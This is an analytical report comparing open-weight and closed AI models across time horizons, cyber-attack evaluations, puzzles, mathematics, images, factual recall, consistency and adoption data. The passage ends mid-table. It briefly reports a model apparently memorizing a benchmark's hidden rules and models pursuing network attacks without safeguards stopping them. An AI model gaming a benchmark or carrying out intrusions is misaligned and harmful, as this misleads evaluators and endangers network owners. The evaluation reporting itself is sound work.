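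Mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do on their own, normally runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

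Many failures must therefore come from parts of the task that the model cannot do, however often it tries. A longer task is more likely to include such a part, and also gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

### Time horizons of open models

METR expresses this ability as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. It does not say how long the model itself can work. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, records their times, and fits a curve to each model's results:

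chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The longest horizon among closed models had roughly doubled in three and a half months. At that pace, an open model three and a half months behind would manage tasks only half as long, even if it nearly tied on short questions. Both figures are rough estimates, because METR's tests at the time included only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

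METR has tested few open models. In a preliminary evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, it found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. That is a lag of half a year or more, compared with the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its results in November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 came out. Over the next six months it added eight closed models and no open ones, so its results don't include Kimi K3. Open models take extra work to test because METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and promises not to keep METR's private tasks.

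Time horizons are also becoming less useful at the frontier. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, so a tie above that level would mean as little as a tie on a saturated benchmark. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

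### Long tasks that both kinds of model attempted

CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 included both short questions and agent tasks:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 89.3% | 89.8% | 0.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 6.8 points |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5% | 65.6% | 15.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 33.5 points |

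The gap is widest on Cybench, where GPT-5 did unusually well. Anthropic's closed Opus 4 scored 46.9% on it, below the 49.5% of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on the other three tests. Hacking ability therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains its models as well as on whether it publishes the weights.

Results on long tasks in 2026 are mixed, so length alone does not put an open model behind. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the long programming jobs in SWE-Marathon, though Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Kimi K3 also came second on the office projects in AA-Briefcase, but DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed far behind on rewriting whole programs in PortBench.

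K3.1 Pro's record is just as uneven. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, but K3.1 Pro seems to have memorized some of that benchmark's hidden rules. On the scientific version of the test, it trails Astra by 30 points. After its extra training, K3.1 Pro scored 54 points higher than K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only about five points higher on Moonshot's own benchmark of long programming tasks (61.2% compared with 55.95%).

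Moonshot also describes a project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a human body walking. Over 167 assignments and 420 reviews, the simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. The model can evidently sustain a long project, but this is one success that Moonshot picked, so it doesn't show how often the model does so or whether a closed model would have done better.

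### Kimi K3 on hacking tests

Hacking tests are a useful check on claims that a model matches the frontier because developers often leave them out of launch announcements. Moonshot's launch table for K3 had none, but a week later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model receives a flaw and has to build an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. It earns partial credit for intermediate stages, and the last stage gives the attacker full control. The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

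| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap is clearest in the exploit results. K3 made partial progress on many flaws but failed to complete an exploit in any of the 41 tasks. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the leading models' 49%.

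K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If all 32 steps were equally hard and errors were independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 93% per step for K3 and 99% for the closed models. Over 32 steps, a gap of six points per step would be enough to produce this difference in completed attacks. K3 is still dangerous, because UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

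The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American models. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it overstates what the public can get from the closed models. A criminal choosing between K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on might well find K3 more useful.

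### The cyber lag in months

Estimates of the lag depend on the kind of hacking tested. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, a range that press reports later quoted. The two ends come from different tests of the same model, GLM-5.2. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

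DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same pattern. On narrow tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. But it did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and not at the frontier for hacking even at release.

On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with an average of four months in overall ability earlier in the year. According to Barry, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week later, so the estimate does not include it. The Decoder reports a similar lag of about 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research study, which used 291 hacking tasks and time horizons like METR's. It also reports that the best models' time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could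 handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits against six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's December tests compared K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

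| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company network with basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: well-secured network with no planted way in | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

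K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach this level. Safeguards gave neither model an advantage in the comparison, because UK AISI had disabled them on Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. A successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

The results support calling the models comparable, but not equal. With ten attempts each, the margin of error for the difference between three successes and two is almost 40 percentage points. The average step counts are also close, which makes a large difference less likely, though UK AISI says it can't rule out a modest one. The tie at zero on the hardest range shows only that the range is too hard for both models.

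K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released almost five months after, so UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed broadly the same. Meanwhile, newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, completed Zero Energy in every run that finished. UK AISI expects open models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

The tests also left out exploit development, K3's weakest point in July. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and Maier explains that this meant reducing its ability to write working exploits. K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 at working through a network and still trail it badly at writing exploits.

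### Why the gap is wider here

**Missing training data.** K3 may have learned little about exploits because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, which refuses many hacking requests, or because Moonshot left hacking out of the training data. The Decoder suggests the first explanation, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's output. K3's scores fit both explanations, so they are poor evidence of copying.

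Missing training data also can't explain every open model's lag. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on narrow hacking tasks held at all four difficulty levels and did not exceed the average lag in overall ability at the time. If its training had lacked hacking data, it should have done worse on these tasks.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, also improved at exploits. In an Anthropic test quoted by Willison (2026), GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials. Claude Mythos Preview, which had come out in April, did so in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The test had only 100 tasks, too few to tell 4% from 6%. Anthropic benefits if open models look dangerous, but the result agrees with Epoch's finding that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits.

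The best evidence that open models have had less training on long tasks comes from UK AISI's July tests, in which GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both did relatively worse on the long attack than on narrow tasks. UK AISI treats the difference with caution because it had far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also points out that a record of steps can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped, which looks more like one obstacle it couldn't get past than a steady build-up of small errors.

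K3 may have struggled with long attacks because it had too little reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more of that training, is a partial test of this explanation. Its tie with Mythos 5 suggests that it improved, even though Moonshot was trying to limit its hacking. But UK AISI used new ranges in December, so the two Kimi models' results aren't directly comparable. Running both models on the same range would show how much the extra training helped.

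**Testers can understate a model's ability by giving it too few tokens.** In the Lyptus study of hacking tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget went from two million tokens to ten million. A fixed limit may hurt the Kimi models more than others. Artificial Analysis reports that K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in K3's network test and 200 million in K3.1 Pro's, so part of the apparent improvement could come from the larger budget.

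UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. But when it raised the token limit on narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Nobody has published a similar check for the long ranges, where the token limit is more likely to matter. On ExploitBench, a slight underestimate could not explain the gap between no full exploits and 20.

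## Where equal scores hide a gap: new puzzles, images, facts and consistency

The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores within four points of the best closed models on one set of abstract puzzles, but trails them by more than 90 points on another set from the same makers. Similar gaps appear in research mathematics, images and factual recall, and an average over many benchmarks can hide them as easily as it hides a gap in hacking.

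### Abstract puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that a model is unlikely to have seen before. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model is shown a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out what its moves do and how to win, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves.

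ARC Prize's *Results* includes these four models, which are dated within ten days of each other in October 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open (open) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed, small) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

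Open models are catching up on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. By ARC Prize's measurements, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set a record for open models in July 2026 with 60.4% at $1.59 per task, and V4.1 Flash beat it three months later with 78.1%. Its score is close to the 79% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, a closed model about six months older, though CAISI scores the test in its own way. The best closed models now score above 90% and have less than 10 points left to gain, so the gap in points will probably shrink whether or not the gap in ability does.

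K3 also needed its maximum effort setting to reach 60.4%. At low effort it scored 12.4%.

The open models in the table scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap may come from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra needed this adapter for its near-perfect score and got 62.7% without it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The harness can't explain the whole gap, though, because V4.1 Flash is 57 points behind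 Astra's score on the standard harness.

Haiku 5.5 did worse than V4.1 Flash on both of the newer tests, so closed weights alone don't give a model an advantage. Size may matter, since both are the smaller models in their families. The best evidence against size as the main cause comes from ARC Prize's yearly competition, where entries run without internet access and so must use downloadable models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before, and that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

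*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one such system works. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as K3. In ARC-AGI-3, each agent makes a short series of moves to test a guess about the rules. It then writes the confirmed and rejected guesses to files, which remain available when its working memory fills up. Even after heavy compression to fit on a single AI chip, the system scored 75.56% on the public ranking. ARC Prize describes an earlier Tufa Labs entry in which a small open model played by writing and running Python code.

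A good scaffold and some tuning can therefore make up for much of what an open model lacks on these games. But these scores do not show that open models match Astra, because they are not among ARC Prize's verified results, Frieder reports the best of several submissions, and the system is designed only to do well on these two tests. A closed model might also improve with the same scaffold.

### Research mathematics

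New math problems have exposed an even clearer gap. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours in early October to solve ten problems, and 30 experts graded the anonymized answers. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 without a special scaffold, and an academic team's scaffold that used Astra solved nine for $1,888. The K3 system cost about $2,000, so a shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain its result.

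A system that could solve a quarter of such problems would still have about a 6% chance of solving none out of ten, but the K3 system's true rate is very unlikely to be near Astra's 70%. The reviewers judged the K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, released seven months before K3. K3's poor result on FrontierMath is consistent with that judgment.

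K3 was the largest open model so far, so size is a poor explanation here too. A more plausible one is that it had too little reinforcement learning on proofs. Testing K3.1 Pro on the same problems would help check this, because it had much more reinforcement learning. But it launched after the test, so its developers would first have to rule out that it had seen the published solutions.

### Images and space

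In September 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could find mistakes in IKEA furniture assembly by comparing photos with the instructions. The test used 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and GPT-6 Astra now leads. Open models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on Epoch's general index earlier in the year. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an AI-written news brief, names Kimi K3 as the open model in question.

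The figure of seven months is a rough estimate. The best score rose by about five points a month. If that pace was steady, a model seven months behind would have scored about 44%. With 60 photos, the margin of error for the difference between 44% and 80% is 16 points, or about three months of progress. The lag could therefore be four to ten months, and the true range is probably wider because all the photos come from three pieces of furniture. The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that open models are further behind on images than they are overall.

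This kind of task is hard for closed models too. In an earlier article, Epoch AI judged that AI's visual and spatial reasoning lagged behind its reasoning about text. Epoch AI's staff had laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of furniture and asked models which step of the manual each part first appeared in.

K3's size again makes it hard to blame a lack of capacity. It did well on a test of visual reasoning but clearly trailed Claude Fable 5 at operating a computer through its screen. Uneven training on images would produce this variation across image tasks. Raising the effort setting may not help much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra reasoning improves answers about images far less than answers about text.

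### Rare facts and admitting ignorance

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer such as a name or a date. The model answers from memory, and the harness marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In DeepSeek's own paper on R1, the model nearly tied OpenAI's o1 on MMLU, with 90.8% to o1's 91.8%, but trailed it by almost 17 points on SimpleQA, with 30.1% to 47.0%.

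Several causes seem to be at work:

- **Training data.** DeepSeek V3, the model behind R1, scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a Chinese test of the same kind, V3 was ahead by 68.0% to 58.7%. A model that was simply too small to store facts should have trailed on both.
- **Size.** OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are similar except in size. The one with about 120 billion parameters answered 16.8% of SimpleQA correctly, and the one with about 20 billion answered 6.7%.
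- **Tuning.** R1 scored 63.7% on the Chinese test, below V3, mainly because its safety training made it refuse some questions.

A plain percentage of correct answers rewards guessing, since a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions, corrects for this:

index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Given 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 50 right scores 0. A model that gets 40 right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 50 scores 30. The second model gives fewer correct answers, but its user is much less likely to receive a false one. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and all three were closed.

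These comparisons are too old to settle a claim about Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. Open models have grown since R1, which had 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's largest model now has 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and K3 is larger still. The added size should help them recall more facts, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at declining questions they would get wrong. In October, First Proof deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank, but every answer the K3 system submitted still contained major errors.

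### Long documents and other languages

Open models may no longer trail in handling long documents. Most good models can now find a single odd sentence in a long text, so newer tests are harder. In one from OpenAI, the model must repeat its answer to, say, the third of several almost identical requests hidden in a very long conversation. In others, it must combine facts from several documents to answer questions.

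K3 came first on the long-document test in Moonshot's own table. That result has independent support from AA-Briefcase, where a model has to search hundreds of files and both K3 and K3.1 Pro did well. If an open model does badly on long documents, the tester should first check that the host accepts texts of that length.

There is less evidence on languages other than English and Chinese. DeepSeek warned in its R1 paper that it had optimised the model for those two languages, and that R1 might reason and answer in English when a user wrote in another one. By that account, the weakness comes from training and tuning, which a developer can change. Alibaba has advertised support for 119 languages since its Qwen3 models of 2025, but that doesn't show how well a model works in each.

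A tester can measure the effect by giving both models the same questions in English and in translation. Suppose the closed model drops from 90% to 86% and the open model from 89% to 78%. The gap is one point in English but eight in the other language, so a claim of parity based on the English scores would mislead speakers of that language. A native speaker should check the translations, because a badly translated question lowers both scores for reasons unrelated to the models' ability.

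### Consistency

A model that can do a task may still fail it on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers released on 24 November 2026, measures how often this happens with easy questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family contains an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

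Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and compared three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | Share of prompts right on one attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Ceiling | Share of families with at least one success | 100% |
| Floor | Share of families with success throughout | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The top five models all succeeded at least once in every family, so a missing ability can't explain their failures. Small, scattered errors can explain the failures because such errors add up, as they do on long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of prompts right will get four in a row right 92% of the time, and one that gets 96% right will do so 85% of the time. The measured floors are close to these rates or slightly lower. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, at 92.4%. Images caused 73% of all wrong answers.

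The results don't support a general rule that open models are less consistent than closed ones. Kelly and colleagues chart 12 of the 18 models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between ceiling and floor among those 12 runs from 7.6 to 80.1 points, the same range as for all 18, so models from the three leading closed developers include both the most and the least consistent. An open model's single-try score is a poor guide to where it falls in that range.

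The choice of questions could also make an open model look better than it is. Each original question had to make at least one of five models fail in four attempts, and all five were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The exam therefore covers known failures of those companies' models but may miss different weak spots in another developer's model. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is running a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes to find more failures.

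With 136 families, the margin of error for a floor near 86% is about 6 points. A tie on this measure is still more informative than a tie on single attempts, because a two-point difference between 97% and 95% grows to about seven points over four attempts.

### Skills with little or no gap

Open models have matched recent closed ones on short science questions, competition mathematics, office projects and, for a while in July, web design. Tax work may be another example. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests agents on such work, the open GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, less than a point below GPT-6.1 Sol, more than four points above Claude Sonnet 5 and eight above K3. All of these scores are low, so there was room for a gap to appear.

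### Tests to add to a claim of parity

The following tests cover skills that a headline score can hide. Both models should take each test under the same conditions.

1. **New puzzles.** Run ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that lets both models keep their reasoning between moves.
2. **Images.** Use at least 100 photos or diagrams from real work, with questions about position and order as well as about what the picture contains.
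3. **Facts.** Ask short questions from the relevant field without web access, and subtract a point for every wrong answer.
4. **Long documents.** Use a text as long as any the model will have to handle, and ask questions that depend on several passages.
5. **Languages.** Repeat some of the questions in every language that users will write in, and compare how far each model's score drops.
6. **Consistency.** Run 100 easy tasks four times each, with small changes in wording, and count only those that the model gets right every time. About a fifth of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are public and can serve as a model for writing new ones.

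## User reports and adoption as evidence

User reports are useful because someone who has worked with two models for months may notice weaknesses that no test covers. However, reports from different sources show different things.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions from the first week | Successes and failures that deserve a proper test | Luck, excitement, launch faults, payment |
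| Blind trials on a user's own tasks | Which model does that user's work better | Chance, if there are few tasks |
| Shares of usage on services that offer both kinds of model | Which models customers find worth their price | Low prices, free offers, wordy models |
| Firms that replace a closed model for demanding work | The open model is good enough for that work | Savings, privacy, legal limits |

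### First-week impressions

Much of the early talk about Kimi K3 had little to do with its capabilities. GlobalData, which tracks social media commentary, found that technology influencers mostly worried about America's lead over China, according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek's R1.

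People who tried K3 disagreed about how good it was. StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief*, a podcast summary, collects several verdicts. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, praised a graphics program that K3 wrote, but found that K3 failed at a murder mystery and had trouble auditing statistics. A developer at OpenCode, which makes a programming agent, saw K3 spend three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and still fail to fix a button's colour. Guillermo Rauch, whose company makes the web framework Next.js, pointed out that K3 was the first open model to beat every closed one on the Next.js benchmark.

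Conflicting user reports can all be true. If a model succeeds at half of what people ask and a thousand people try one task each, about 500 will have a success to post about and 500 a failure. Counting the posts doesn't give the success rate, because people choose what to post.

Early complaints may also be about the service rather than the model. When K3.1 Pro came out, one user's test drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took an hour and 47 minutes and used 87% of a five-hour allowance. Another developer recorded 42,000 tokens after typing only "hello". Moonshot apologised on 26 October and promised to make the model start fewer unnecessary subagents (helpers that work on parts of a task) and write shorter output. Someone who ran the weights in a different scaffold might not have had the problem.

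Anthropic and Moonshot dispute which model some Kimi users were talking to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro因额度消耗问题道歉* (China Entrepreneur, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding about 300,000 of these users' requests to Claude. Moonshot denied this the next day and said it would take legal action. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its accusation needs independent confirmation. A tester can avoid the question by running the downloaded weights.

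### The allegation of paid praise

On 24 October 2026, just after the launch of K3.1 Pro, an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying influencers outside China to promote its model and asking them not to label the posts as paid. According to the account of the allegation in *Kimi 半年三次道歉* (华, 2026), Moonshot had also supplied a template for the promotion.

Moonshot had not responded to the allegation when China Entrepreneur published its article on 30 October. The company's apology four days earlier was about usage limits. An article by 华 on 2 November described the apology and the continuing complaints but did not mention any response about influencers.

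The two articles establish that someone publicly made the accusation and that Moonshot had not answered it for at least several days. Neither names an influencer who took the money or estimates how much of the praise was paid for. Moonshot's silence is not an admission, and the allegation is no reason to doubt K3.1 Pro's scores from Artificial Analysis, which don't depend on what influencers post.

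Closed services face similar accusations. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in April, Nikita Bier of X publicly asked the AI search company Perplexity to stop "undisclosed promotion campaigns". Bier was responding to a user who claimed to have infiltrated networks that coordinated promotional posts. Since readers can rarely tell which praise is paid, they should give weight only to posts that include the task, the output and the cost, so that others can repeat the test.

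### Usage on OpenRouter

Most public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. The payments company Stripe bought it in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). Both companies benefit if people treat OpenRouter's traffic as representative of the whole market.

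Open models are very popular on OpenRouter. Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of usage in March to more than half by summer, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), a report for Sacra, which sells research on private companies. In the week to 22 November, six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That count is by country, so it could include closed models. In early December, two versions of the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first and second in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with 78 and 13 trillion tokens a week, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth.

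Price explains V4.1 Flash's lead in usage better than ability does, since K3.1 Pro beat it on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek charged as little as 1 yuan per million input tokens at quiet times, while Moonshot charged 13 yuan for K3.1 Pro. At those prices, if customers spent equal amounts on input for the two models, DeepSeek would handle 93% of the tokens.

Ranking models by spending corrects for this. OpenRouter users spent more on Anthropic's models than on Google's all year until 30 November, when Google's moved ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). So Anthropic could lead Google in spending during months when cheap Chinese models led in tokens. But that comparison covers two closed developers and doesn't give open models' share of spending.

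Wordy models also get higher token counts. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025, and they may reread their own work hundreds of times in one task, as OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) explains. In one developer's test, K3.1 Pro used 1.44 million tokens on a task for which K3 needed 0.61 million. At that rate, if every K3 user switched to K3.1 Pro and did the same work, Kimi's token count would more than double. Free offers can also inflate token counts, and Dataconomy reports that they did so for MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese open model.

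TBPN Digest (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1–2% in February and noted that its usage leans towards open models, because developers who want a closed model usually go straight to the company that makes it. But no service counts the tokens of people who run an open model on their own machines.

In SemiAnalysis, Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, which they say was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The dates are about five months apart, in a year when OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 to 250 trillion tokens, so the comparison could be far too favourable to Fireworks. It also excludes ChatGPT use.

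In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert builds open models and sells research on them, so he has no obvious reason to play down the data. He relies mainly on OpenRouter and three hosting startups because he has not seen the large cloud companies report open and closed models separately.

### Firms that replace a closed model

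A firm that moves difficult work to an open model and keeps it there provides better evidence than a token count, because the firm faces the consequences if the work goes wrong. SemiAnalysis comes closest to claiming that this is happening on a large scale. It argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do much of the work behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. SemiAnalysis sells financial models of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it benefits from interest in the question whatever the answer.

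The claim is about what the models can do, so it doesn't show how much of that work has moved from Claude to Kimi. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August, according to press reports cited by China Entrepreneur. That is under 2% of Anthropic's. The comparison understates the use of Kimi models, because they cost less and other hosts also sell access to them, but it makes a mass move by that date unlikely.

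David Heinemeier Hansson, a founder of the software company 37signals, made Kimi K2 his everyday model for fixing bugs, according to TBPN Digest. Fortune reports that many developers say GLM-5.2 works almost as well as the top American models for less money. Both reports support the view that open models are good enough for a lot of programming. Neither shows that they match the frontier, because fixing bugs is only one kind of work and "almost as well" is short of parity.

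Firms may choose an open model for several reasons unrelated to equal ability:

- **Price.** A customer may accept somewhat worse answers at a tenth of the cost.
- **Privacy and local hosting.** A hospital that can't send records to an outside server has to choose among models it can run itself. The best closed model isn't one of its options.
- **Law.** A firm may avoid Chinese models because it fears new American restrictions. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies signed a letter against such restrictions in July, which shows that they want access to these models but not that they consider them equal to Claude.
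- **Supply.** Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because it was running out of computing capacity. Its licence for K3 also requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Both can hold usage down however good the model is.

Adoption is more informative when these factors work against it. A firm that pays twice as much for a closed model probably finds it better, unless habit or a contract keeps it from switching. Customers who stay with an open model after a price rise must value it at more than the old price. 华 reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that customers had stayed after the company raised its prices, though Liang had an incentive to give investors good news.

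A listing in a company's catalogue is weaker evidence than any of this. Amazon added K3 to its Bedrock service in September, and business customers of OpenAI's programming tool Codex could pay to use K3 from October. These listings made K3 easier for customers to use, but they don't show how many used it or for what.

### Cost per finished task

A buyer can get a better comparison by adding up what it costs to get a piece of work done with each model:

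cost per finished task = (model charges + hourly wage × hours of checking and correcting) / tasks finished

The price per token can mislead even about the first part of this sum. Moonshot charged a third less per token for K3.1 Pro than for K3. But in the test where K3.1 Pro used 2.4 times as many tokens as K3, it would have cost about 57% more, assuming the same mix of input and output. One long-standing subscriber found that both models cost about the same per task. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more per office task than Claude Opus 4.8.

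Human time usually matters more. Suppose a company gives 100 tasks to each of two models, and its staff cost $60 an hour:

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $200 | $400 |
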